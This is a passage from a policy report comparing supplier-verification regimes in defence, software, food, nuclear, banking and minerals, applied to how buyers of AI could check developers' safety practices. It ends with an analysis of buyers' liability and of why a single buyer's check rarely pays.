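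A company without the right status can't win the contract. One that misstates its security can also face a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly bill it on false grounds. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the government didn't point to any data breach. The government alleged, among other things, that ILC had stored protected documents with an outside cloud provider for 20 months without ensuring that the provider met security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's.

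That allegation concerns a buyer of cloud services that failed to check its supplier. The rule was enforceable because ILC's contracts named a security baseline and investigators could find out whether the provider met it. An AI buyer whose contract only required it to choose a "responsible" developer would be much harder to pursue.

### The Pentagon suspended outside assessments before they became compulsory

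Only the first phase of CMMC is in force. Since 10 November 2025, contractors have had to assess themselves and affirm the result. Many were due to need an outside assessment to compete for contracts from 10 November 2026, with Level 3 reviews following a year later and full coverage in 2028. The Department of War suspended all of these later steps in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, published on 13 July 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* describes a binding instruction of 3 September for contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts and new solicitations. Contractors still have to meet the NIST requirements, and the government can still inspect selected companies.

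The Pentagon's main reason was the cost to small suppliers. It had estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, put the total at $593,800. CSIS explains that the Pentagon's figure is for a company that already meets the 110 requirements, and leaves out new systems and security staff. Critics of CMMC sometimes blamed the assessment for expenses that companies should have paid years earlier.

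The Small Business Administration estimated the cost at $388,600 for small firms that could assess themselves, about two-thirds of the figure for those that needed an outside assessor. Most of the expense therefore seems to come from the security work and the paperwork, which the suspension leaves in place. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which summarises reporting by Federal News Network, notes that companies consulted by the Pentagon often complained about software licences, documentation and uncertainty over which information needed protection, though some also objected to assessors' fees.

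Any of these figures may be too much for a very small firm. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, said the company had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, repairs and an assessor. Lattie wanted the Pentagon to keep the standard but mark protected information more precisely, so that fewer companies would need certificates (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*).

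There were also too few assessors. By late 2025 the Pentagon had 92 approved assessment organisations with 633 certified assessors, while ExecutiveGov puts the number of contractors needing Level 2 certification at about 80,000. If each needed an outside assessment every three years, the organisations would have to complete nearly 27,000 a year, or about 290 each. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the Pentagon needed thousands of assessment organisations. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage, and that too many waivers would defeat the purpose of the programme.

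The Pentagon had also not vetted the assessors properly. The DoD inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) recommended confirming that every assessment organisation had signed its code of conduct, had a certified quality-control lead and employed the assessors it claimed. One would expect these checks before an organisation issued its first certificate.

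Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the suspension, saying that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment covers only one point in time. Davies is right that a company can pass an assessment and later grow careless, but a self-assessment has the same weakness, and the inspector general had already found contractors' own reports unreliable. Ramish and Prince, two lawyers for contractors, argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (2026) that companies may now face more legal risk, since the government will scrutinise their own statements more closely.

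Some prime contractors still ask for certificates. In a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing the Phase II requirements for subcontractors, and 39.5% were undecided (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Redspin has an interest in that result, but buyers have their own reasons to want outside evidence once a standard exists.

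Buyers can also ask for too much. CSIS found that prime contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work didn't involve protected information, in case it later did. Similarly, if an AI rule didn't make clear which purchases it covered, a bank's lawyers might demand a frontier developer's certificate from the maker of a spam filter.

The shortage of assessors should be easier to avoid in AI. Defence contractors hold different information on different computers, so tens of thousands of them need separate assessments. Few developers train the most advanced models, and one audit of each could serve all its customers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost a million dollars or more, which is a lot for a machine shop but very little for a developer that has spent $1 billion on AI. Finding enough people who can judge a test for dangerous capabilities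 may still be difficult. If lawmakers also demanded a certificate from every integrator, small software firms would face the same costs and queues as SmartCert.

### Software suppliers no longer have to sign a common form

Federal agencies used to collect a simpler document from software companies, an attestation that the company followed secure development practices. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain one before using certain software. Lipner explains in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the practices came from a NIST framework and that their selection went back to a presidential order of May 2021. The White House approved a common form for the attestation in March 2024.

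The agency's job was mostly to collect the signed form and keep it on file. If a company couldn't attest to every practice, the agency needed a plan for closing the gaps, an extension or a waiver. Otherwise, it had to stop using the software. A company that knowingly lied on the form risked prosecution for making a false statement to the government. But nobody routinely inspected how the company wrote its software, so the system depended on the company's word.

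On 23 January 2026 the budget office withdrew the requirement. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the office's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The office also argued that the form had kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their needs and did not address insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form.

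Lipner, who heads the software-security industry group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden, saying that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework already and have the records to show it. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only some of the framework's practices. Smaller companies without such a programme may have found the form harder, but their practices are the ones an agency would most want to ask about.

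The criticism that the form was "unproven" is fairer. A signature is weak evidence of secure software, and the experience of CMMC suggests that some suppliers would have signed too readily. But agencies had used the common form for less than two years, too short a time to expect much proof either way. The budget office could have sent inspectors to a sample of the companies that had signed to find out how many of the forms were true. The neglect of hardware was a reason to expand the form rather than drop it.

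The new arrangement may not be easier for sellers. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for companies, because each agency can now decide what to request. An AI developer with hundreds of large customers would face the same problem if each sent its own questionnaire. With a common form, the developer could answer once, and buyers could compare its answers with its rivals'.

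Attestation could also be quick to introduce for AI. A developer could sign a statement that, before release, it had tested whether a named version of its model could help with biological weapons, and that it knew of no theft of the weights. This would cost little, and the bank that gets no answer to its question about weapons tests could at least ask for the statement. The statement would have to make claims specific enough to be proved false, because a developer could promise to "take safety seriously" without risking anything.

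The software rule was also easy to remove. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the Trump administration had earlier dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing regulations. The requirement existed only in two memoranda, and a new four-paragraph memorandum ended it. By contrast, a pharmacist's duty to check a wholesaler is in a statute, which only Congress can repeal. A developer deciding whether to pay for annual audits would want to know how easily the government could remove its customers' duty to check.

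### What an AI document check still lacks

A document check works only if there is a clear standard, an official list, a supplier the buyer can identify, and someone who inspects the work behind the document. The four industries meet these conditions to different degrees, and the American AI market meets them least.

| | Clear standard | Official list | Identifiable supplier | Inspection behind the document |
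|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | State licensing rules | State licence sites and FDA's database | Yes, down to the facility | State regulators |
| Aircraft parts | Approved designs and repair methods | Approved factories and repair shops | Not always, when a broker sells the part | Aviation authorities |
| Defence | NIST's requirements | A database closed to other contractors | Yes | Since July 2026, selected government assessments |
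| Software, until January 2026 | Selected practices from NIST's framework | Attestations that agencies collected | Yes | None as a matter of routine |
| AI safety in the United States | None that developers must meet | None | Usually for model access, often not for finished products | Auditors that six companies have promised to hire |

A strength in one column doesn't make up for a gap in another. The Pentagon had a detailed standard and knew who its contractors were, but without inspections it couldn't tell who complied. Aviation authorities inspected approved factories, but this didn't protect customers who were given forged certificates. China has an official list of filed AI models, but the standard behind it includes no test of dangerous capabilities.

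The order in which a government introduces a standard, audits and a duty for buyers to check also matters. The Pentagon announced a date for compulsory certificates before it knew whether there would be enough assessors, and it dropped the date when small suppliers protested. For AI, a regulator could first agree on a standard and have auditors examine the largest developers, then publish a list showing each developer, the model versions covered, the auditor and the date. A hospital could check that list in a few minutes. If the duty to check came first, the hospital would have to ask for a certificate that no developer could yet obtain, or accept whatever certificate the developer had.

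## Industries where buyers audit suppliers or share the work

A hospital that looks up a developer on an official list relies on someone else's inspection. Buyers in some other industries have to judge more for themselves. American food importers must determine what could make a product dangerous and whether the foreign factory controls that danger. Nuclear utilities send their own staff to inspect suppliers and share the results. European banks must examine their cloud providers, even though supervisors now also inspect the most important ones.

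### American food importers must assess foreign suppliers

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 made American importers responsible for verifying that food from abroad meets US safety standards. The rule for its Foreign Supplier Verification Program appeared in the Federal Register in 2015 and took effect on 26 January 2016, according to FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Foreign Supplier Verification Programs*. Importers had to comply in stages, starting in May 2017.

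Suppose a company imports tahini, a paste of ground sesame seeds. It has to take four steps:

1. **Analyse the hazards.** The importer lists the dangers it knows of or should foresee, and considers how likely and how serious each one is. Sesame seeds can carry salmonella, which the factory should kill by roasting them.
2. **Evaluate the supplier.** The importer looks at the factory's procedures, its history with FDA, its past test results and how quickly it has fixed problems. It must repeat this at least every three years, and sooner if it learns something worrying.
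3. **Choose how to verify.** The importer can audit the factory, test samples or review the factory's safety records. If a hazard could kill or seriously injure people, the normal choice is an audit before the first shipment and one every year after that. An importer that prefers another method must explain in writing why it is good enough.
4. **Correct problems.** If the factory isn't controlling the hazard, the importer must act promptly, which may mean buying nothing more from it until it does.

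A food importer without a food scientist can use a hazard analysis done by someone else, even the supplier. The FSVP rule, quoted in the online discussion *FSVP Hazard Analysis*, requires the importer to review that analysis and document the review. Very small importers can mostly rely on a written assurance from the supplier.

FDA judges importers largely by their records, and its *Foreign Supplier Verification Programs for Importers of Food for Humans and Animals* lists the records it expects for each step. Many importers have no such records, and an importer's failure to develop a verification programme at all has repeatedly been the most common violation in FDA's yearly summaries of food company inspections. FDA chooses which importers to visit, so the summaries don't show what share of all importers comply. FDA sent the first warning letter in July 2019 to a Florida company whose imported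 tahini it had linked to a salmonella outbreak.

Importers' checks matter partly because the government inspects so few foreign food plants itself. In 2025, GAO reported that FDA had never met its target for these inspections, according to Food Safety Magazine. In 2019, its best year, FDA inspected 1,727 plants, 9% of its target of 19,200.

A bank could follow the same four steps with an AI developer. For the hazard analysis, it could use a published list of catastrophic risks instead of writing its own. Verification would be harder. A laboratory can test tahini for salmonella by a standard method, and the importer can compare the factory's procedures with FDA's requirements, but the bank has no comparable test or requirements for judging a developer's precautions.

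The importer's duty also covers only part of the supply chain. In 2023, pouches of apple purée made in Ecuador exposed hundreds of American children to lead. The lead was in cinnamon that the purée maker had bought from another company. The FDA said it had limited power over foreign companies whose ingredients go into someone else's product before export. An importer could ask the purée maker how it checked its spices, but the program didn't require the importer to assess the company that ground the cinnamon. A rule requiring a hospital to check only the maker of its AI scribe would have the same weakness, because the scribe's model comes from a company further up the chain.

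### Nestlé rejected a peanut supplier that Kellogg trusted

Before the importer programme existed, a domestic food scandal showed how much can depend on who checks a supplier. The Peanut Corporation of America supplied peanut products to other food companies from plants in Blakely, Georgia, and Plainview, Texas. In January 2009, health officials traced a nationwide salmonella outbreak to the Georgia plant.

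A congressional subcommittee chaired by Bart Stupak, a Democrat from Michigan, held two hearings. The outbreak had caused an estimated 550 illnesses and eight deaths in 43 states by the first hearing, on 11 February 2009, according to *The Salmonella Outbreak* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2009). By the second, on 19 March, officials had attributed at least 667 illnesses and nine deaths to it, according to *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply* (Stupak, 2009).

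Peanut Corporation's products had tested positive for salmonella 12 times since June 2007, and the company had kept selling them. Kellogg, which used the company's peanut paste in crackers, had required an audit of the Georgia plant but let the supplier choose and pay the auditor, AIB. Representative Bart Stupak's staff obtained reports from two earlier visits by auditors who worked for Nestlé, a potential customer.

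| Date | Plant | Auditor | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Georgia | Nestlé's own staff | Nestlé | No plan for controlling hazards such as salmonella; rodent droppings and live beetles |
| 2006 | Texas | Nestlé's own staff | Nestlé | Similar problems; Nestlé USA rejected the company as a supplier |
| 2007 | Georgia | AIB | Peanut Corporation | "Superior" |
| March 2008 | Georgia | AIB | Peanut Corporation | "Superior" |

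The two AIB ratings come from a Kellogg spokeswoman quoted in Quality Assurance Magazine's *Kellogg Scrutinizes Food Suppliers Due to Peanut Recall*. The New York Times' *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* describes the 2008 visit. The auditor, an expert in fresh produce, didn't know that peanuts readily carry salmonella, and had less than a day to inspect a plant that handled several million pounds of peanuts a month. The audit didn't include testing for salmonella, and the plant's manager knew the visit was coming.

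Kellogg's chief executive, David Mackay, told Congress that besides relying on the audits, the company used suppliers' certificates, tested ingredients itself and assessed which ones were risky (CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009)). But Kellogg never required Peanut Corporation to share the results of its internal salmonella tests. Asking for them might not have been enough. The head of King Nut, another customer, heard rumours of contamination and asked Peanut Corporation's president whether the company had had any problems with salmonella. The president said no. A false answer in writing would at least have given King Nut a stronger legal claim.

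Stupak concluded that auditors' findings were completely different when Peanut Corporation wasn't paying them. The audits show that a customer could find serious problems at these plants by sending its own people, but they don't prove that AIB missed the problems because of who paid it. Nestlé's staff inspected the Georgia plant five years before AIB's first "superior" rating, and conditions could have changed in between. Nestlé's auditors may also have known more about peanuts, had more time or worked to a stricter standard. Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around* puts the cost of a Nestlé audit at about $1,800, compared with about $1,000 for AIB's standard one.

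One piece of Stupak's evidence is also doubtful. Stupak quoted a friendly email of December 2008, in which AIB's auditor offered to get the plant "set up for any audit", and said that this audit produced a "superior" rating. According to Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009), AIB's president replied that the email concerned an audit planned for March 2009. The dates support AIB, because its 2008 report was already nine months old when the auditor wrote the email. The president also said that another auditor had praised the plant in 2008. Supermarket News describes an audit by a different firm that April, which found 21 failures and still gave a score of 91. That score was in the bottom quarter, but a customer who saw only the number could have thought it excellent without knowing how generously the firm usually marked.

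Rejecting the supplier didn't fully protect Nestlé either, since two of its affiliates still had to recall products (Medical Xpress, 2009). In a case like AIB's in 2011, an auditor hired by the melon grower Jensen Farms rated it "superior" two months before a listeria outbreak that killed 30 people (Gaffney, 2012, *Congress Slams Third-party Food Facility Audits*). But investigators looked at both companies' audits because people had died, and nobody held hearings about the dirty plants that supplier-paid auditors caught or that customers' own auditors missed.

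The most useful question an AI buyer could copy from this case is whether the supplier's own tests have found anything dangerous. A developer may know of a worrying test result that no certificate mentions, just as Peanut Corporation did. But Kellogg had a much stronger reason to ask than an AI buyer does. Kellogg's own customers ate the crackers, and its recall cost between $65 million and $70 million, whereas a bank might lose nothing if its supplier's model helped criminals attack a water company.

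### Changing who hired the auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether auditors report more honestly when the company they inspect doesn't hire them. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change the hiring arrangement for some companies and not for others.

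Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Even so, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

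The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers picked the auditor by lot, so a factory couldn't shop around for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
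- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also had engineers back-check some factories under the old system, where auditors weren't expecting it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for boiler dust, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors had also reported 73% of the factories as just under the limit, while only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. Reporting a narrow pass was presumably less likely to attract attention than reporting a much lower reading.

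Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, with false reports falling from about 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement probably did not come just from the new system attracting better auditors.

These results can be compared with the invented strict and lenient audits of AI developers by calculating the share of passes that were correct. Under the old system, back-checks found about 56% of readings within the limit, while auditors reported about 84%, so at most about two-thirds of the readings they passed were within the limit. Under the new system, the figures were about 61% and 67%, so at most 92% of passes were correct.

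Factories under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty factories under the old system, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The more honest reports changed factories' behaviour because the regulator acted on them. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

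The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped on its own. The parts also depend on each other. A factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody ever repeated the readings, and an auditor who expects back-checks still gains from a reputation for leniency if factories hire the auditors.

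The Gujarat study is the best evidence available that changing who chooses, pays and monitors auditors can make them more truthful, and it supports funding AI audits from a common pool. Some of its methods should transfer well to AI. A separate team could rerun a sample of an auditor's tests if the developer kept the tested version of the model unchanged. Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can evaluate a frontier developer, and some of them may already work for it, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. An engineer can also repeat a dust reading, but no one can repeat in the same way an auditor's judgement that senior managers take safety seriously.

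### Nuclear utilities share their audits

Customers played no part in the audits under the Gujarat reform. At the second peanut hearing, Mackay also favored one government inspection that every company could rely on, instead of each company repeating the work. American nuclear utilities avoid much of that repetition while still doing the audits themselves.

A utility that runs a reactor buys pumps, valves, cables and control equipment that must work in an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the utility to have a quality-assurance programme that meets 18 criteria, one of which is that it regularly assesses how well its suppliers control quality, more or less often depending on the product's importance and complexity. Many utilities buy from the same suppliers, so without cooperation dozens of teams could visit one valve maker and ask much the same questions.

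In 1989 the utilities set up a joint organisation, now called the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC), to which all US nuclear utilities belong. A joint audit works roughly like this:

1. Members that use a supplier agree on an audit, usually every three years. One utility leads it, and others contribute staff, including technical specialists in what the supplier makes.
2. The team visits the factory with a common checklist. It follows real orders through design, production and testing, and compares what workers do with the written procedures.
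3. The team writes up its findings, and the lead utility makes sure that the supplier corrects them.
4. The other members receive the report. Each must decide whether the audit covered the items it buys and whether the results are good enough.

The last step matters because the utility remains legally responsible. If the team examined a supplier's large valves and a utility buys small ones from a different workshop, that utility has to assess what the audit didn't cover. The regulator also observes some of the joint audits and inspects some suppliers directly, so it has a fair idea of whether the system is reliable.

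Suppliers can still deceive a competent inspector. In 2016, the French company Areva disclosed irregularities in the manufacturing records of about 400 parts that its Le Creusot forge had made since 1965. The forge had customers in several countries, and American regulators identified at least 17 US reactors that contained its components. They found no immediate danger, but expert buyers and their regulators had missed the problem for decades.

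Sharing audits looks even better suited to AI, where a few developers supply very many customers. A regional bank is unlikely to win the right to send inspectors to OpenAI, but 50 banks asking together might. They could hire specialists that none could afford alone. OpenAI would have a reason to agree if one visit replaced 50 questionnaires. The banks could also let each member decide for itself, as the utilities do, which would reduce the risk that competition authorities saw the group as an organised boycott.

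But nuclear utilities are unusually alike. They run similar reactors under one regulator, employ engineers who can assess a valve, and can lose a reactor worth billions if a valve fails. AI customers range from defence ministries to dental practices, and most have no one to put on an inspection team. A valve design can also stay the same for decades, so an audit every three years is reasonable. A developer might release several new models in that time, and the joint team would have to return, or at least review the changes, before each major release. The smallest buyers would need to be able to use the results without contributing an inspector.

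### Europe inspects banks' largest technology suppliers directly

Banks in the European Union run payments, customer accounts and trading on other companies' computers. A cloud provider's failure could stop a bank from operating, and a failure at one of the largest providers could stop hundreds at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, relies on banks to address the risk to each bank and on supervisors to address the risk to many banks at once.

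A bank remains fully responsible for the technology it outsources. Before signing a contract, it must assess the provider and the risk of depending on that provider. If the service supports a critical function, the contract must give the bank the right to inspect and audit the provider, and the bank must have a plan for leaving. The bank can audit jointly with other customers or use certificates, but the detailed rules don't let it rely on certificates alone indefinitely.

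It made sense to keep this duty because the bank decides how much of its business to put on one provider, which data to send and whether to pay for a backup, and the provider's supervisor can't make those decisions for it. But EU lawmakers recognised that banks often struggle to negotiate terms with very large providers, whose contracts are mostly standard. A bank also can't tell from its own contract how many of its competitors depend on the same data centre.

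DORA therefore makes each bank keep a register of its technology contracts and report it to its supervisor. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities combine the registers to identify "critical" providers, considering how much damage a failure would do and how easily customers could switch. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies:

- Cloud and software: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP.
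- Data centres: Equinix and InterXion, part of Digital Realty.
- Telecommunications: Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange.
- Technology services: Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services.
- Financial data and software: Bloomberg, FIS and the London Stock Exchange Group's data business.

One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each provider. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, and the provider pays for this through fees. A provider that withholds information can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The overseer can't force a provider to follow its recommendations. Much of its power comes from the threat of lost customers, because national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or stop using the service if the provider refuses.

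The EU has half of a similar system for AI. The Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models, but the AI Act doesn't require ordinary buyers to report which models they use or to stop using one from a developer that ignores the Commission. Copying the register would be a modest first step. A hospital or bank could list its AI products and the models they use without judging anyone's safety tests, and a regulator could combine the lists to see where dependence was greatest. Compiling the list would also make buyers ask integrators whose models their products used.

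DORA itself won't provide a check on AI developers' safety practices. Its overseers look at whether a provider can keep serving the financial sector securely, so they might examine how Microsoft would recover from an outage but have no obvious reason to ask whether OpenAI tests if its models would help someone build weapons. Several companies on the list develop AI models, but specialist developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral weren't on it. A model can also endanger the public without being important to any bank, so customer numbers would be a poor basis for deciding which developers need the closest inspection.

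### Many companies couldn't trace their minerals

Unlike a bank, which can usually name its cloud provider, an electronics company may not know which mine produced the tin in its circuit boards. In 2010, Congress required companies listed on American stock exchanges to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country, where armed groups were profiting from mines. The Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014.

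More than a thousand companies report each year. GAO sampled the reports to estimate how many companies could say, after an initial inquiry, whether their minerals came from those countries.

| Year of report | Companies that could say where their minerals came from |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 30% |
| 2015 | 49% |
| 2016 | 49% |
| 2017 | 53% |
| 2018 | 56% |

The share rose quickly after the first year and then hardly changed. Even in the fifth year, more than four in ten companies couldn't answer a question much simpler than whether a mine was well run. A phone maker buys circuit boards from a company that buys components from another company, and there may be several more traders and processors before the mine. Each company passes a questionnaire to its supplier, and if one ignores it, every company downstream can be left without an answer.

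Companies made more progress by concentrating on smelters and refiners, which turn ore into metal. There are only a few hundred of these for the four minerals, far fewer than the mines and manufacturers, and almost all the metal passes through one. An industry group, now called the Responsible Minerals Initiative, arranges audits of smelters and publishes the names of those that pass. A phone maker still has to find out which smelters are in its supply chain, but it can then check whether they are on the list instead of sending someone to inspect mines in Congo.

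The few leading AI developers are in the same position as the smelters. The chain is also much shorter, with only an integrator and a cloud provider between the hospital and OpenAI. If every integrator had to name its model and developer, a hospital could trace most of its AI products in an afternoon. Integrators that switch between models, or modify an openly published one, would have to keep this information up to date, which is harder than labelling a metal part that stays the same after it leaves the factory.

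Knowing where a product comes from doesn't guarantee that conditions there will improve. In a 2024 report, GAO found no evidence that the disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. Fighting had spread around small gold mines, perhaps because gold is easy to smuggle and hard to trace. The rule requires companies to investigate and report, but it doesn't forbid them to buy minerals that finance armed groups. A similar rule for AI would require a hospital to name its developer but let it keep buying from that developer regardless of what it learned.

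## Whether the duty should fall on buyers

A hospital that learns its AI developer is careless has more reason to switch if it would have to pay for any resulting harm. Courts already make buyers pay in some situations, and from 9 December 2026 a revised EU law puts more of the cost on companies that sell AI products. But an ordinary buyer still has little to lose if its developer fails to test for dangerous abilities or secures its model weights poorly.

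### Buyers already pay for some of their suppliers' mistakes

In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, a business usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's mistakes, but it can be liable for choosing the contractor carelessly, which lawyers call negligent selection. If a builder hires a haulier without finding out that its drivers have no licences, and a lorry injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian may be able to sue the builder too. A patient might bring a similar claim against a hospital that bought a diagnostic tool from a company with a public record of dangerous errors. The rule is less likely to cover the developer of the model behind the tool, because the hospital didn't hire that developer and may not know who it is.

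A buyer can also be responsible for what its AI system tells people. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$650 in damages because the chatbot on its website had given wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The result would presumably have been the same if another company had built the chatbot.

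American courts would mostly judge such cases under negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that users could therefore be liable for carelessly using a model that someone else trained. Following industry practice isn't a complete defence if the whole industry is careless, but complying with a good published standard can be persuasive evidence of care. A bank's lawyers therefore have some reason to want a safety certificate on file.

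Negligence law covers much less of the harm to strangers. Courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss and seldom hold one party responsible for failing to prevent another's crime. If criminals used a stolen model to attack a water company, its customers would struggle to sue a bank that had only bought access to the same model.

### Europe's new liability rules mainly reach sellers

Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this to software, including AI that customers use over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), so older products stay under the 1985 rules.

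If a faulty AI scribe led a doctor to prescribe the wrong dose, the directive would treat the companies involved as follows:

- The integrator is liable as the scribe's manufacturer. So is a company that sells someone else's scribe under its own name.
- The developer is probably liable as the manufacturer of a component, if its model made the scribe defective. The patient can claim the full amount from either company.
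- An importer is liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU.
- A distributor is liable only if the patient asks it who supplied the scribe and it fails to name a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month.
- A hospital that merely uses the scribe isn't on the list. But the hospital counts as a manufacturer if it builds a tool for its own use, or if it puts a bought one into service after modifying it enough to create a new danger.

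Integrators therefore have good reason to look into the models they build on. A diligent check is no defence under these rules, so it helps only if it leads to a safer product. A contract can't limit the patient's compensation, but a developer's standard terms may limit what the developer repays the integrator. Suppose the patient wins €2 million from an integrator whose contract limits the developer's liability to €100,000. Depending on national law, the integrator might have to bear the other €1.9 million. If the developer had published its model free of charge and outside any commercial activity, the directive wouldn't apply to the developer.

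The directive still doesn't cover most of the harms that a buyer's check would be meant to prevent. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use purely for work, or loss of data that they don't use for work at all. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear any losses its AI agent causes, and that the directive doesn't cover lost money. A manufacturer also has a defence if somebody else caused the product to leave the production process against the manufacturer's will. A developer might use that defence if thieves stole an unreleased model, even if its own poor security had let them in.

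National laws may go further. The law firm Covington's survey of national bills (2025, updated June 2026) reports that Denmark's draft makes distributors liable unless they can show that they weren't negligent. A Danish reseller would want records showing that it had checked its suppliers, so the draft comes close to imposing a duty to check. Other countries are behind schedule. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December 2026, five days before the deadline, that Ireland hadn't yet published a draft. In October, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Spain as at an early stage. Britain is only consulting on a similar change, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) expects the Law Commission's final report in late 2027.

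The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault, including fault by companies that use high-risk systems. It later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parliament's centrist parties disagree about reviving the directive. A Green member who wants stricter rules argued that we don't excuse dangerous faults in other products as innovation.

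### Why one buyer's check rarely pays

A buyer saves money by checking a supplier if

c < p × r × L

where c is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the supplier is unsafe, r is the chance that the check averts the resulting loss, and L is the buyer's own loss.

In an invented example, a check on a developer would cost a bank $20,000. There is a 10% chance that the developer is unsafe, in which case the bank itself would lose $500,000, and the check would have a 20% chance of averting that loss. The expected gain from the check is 0.1 × 0.2 × $500,000 = $10,000, half of what it costs. The check would be worth its cost only if the bank had more than $1 million at stake.

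If the same failure would also cost other people $5 million, the expected gain to everyone is 0.1 × 0.2 × $5.5 million = $110,000. The check is now well worth doing, but the bank still gets only $10,000 of the benefit. A legal duty could get the bank to do the check, and so could making it liable for the other $5 million.

That reasoning works for harm that comes from the bank's own use of the model. If the bank's complaint tool would have leaked customers' letters, choosing a better supplier protects those customers, so r might plausibly be 20%. The reasoning doesn't work for a catastrophe. If the bank learns that the developer guards its weights badly, it can leave before thieves use them to cause $10 billion of damage to power grids. But the developer would still have thousands of other customers, and the thieves could still take the weights from its servers. The check's r is therefore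 close to zero, and so is the expected gain, however large the damage. Making the bank liable for the $10 billion wouldn't help either, because the bank still couldn't prevent the theft and would probably just stop using AI.

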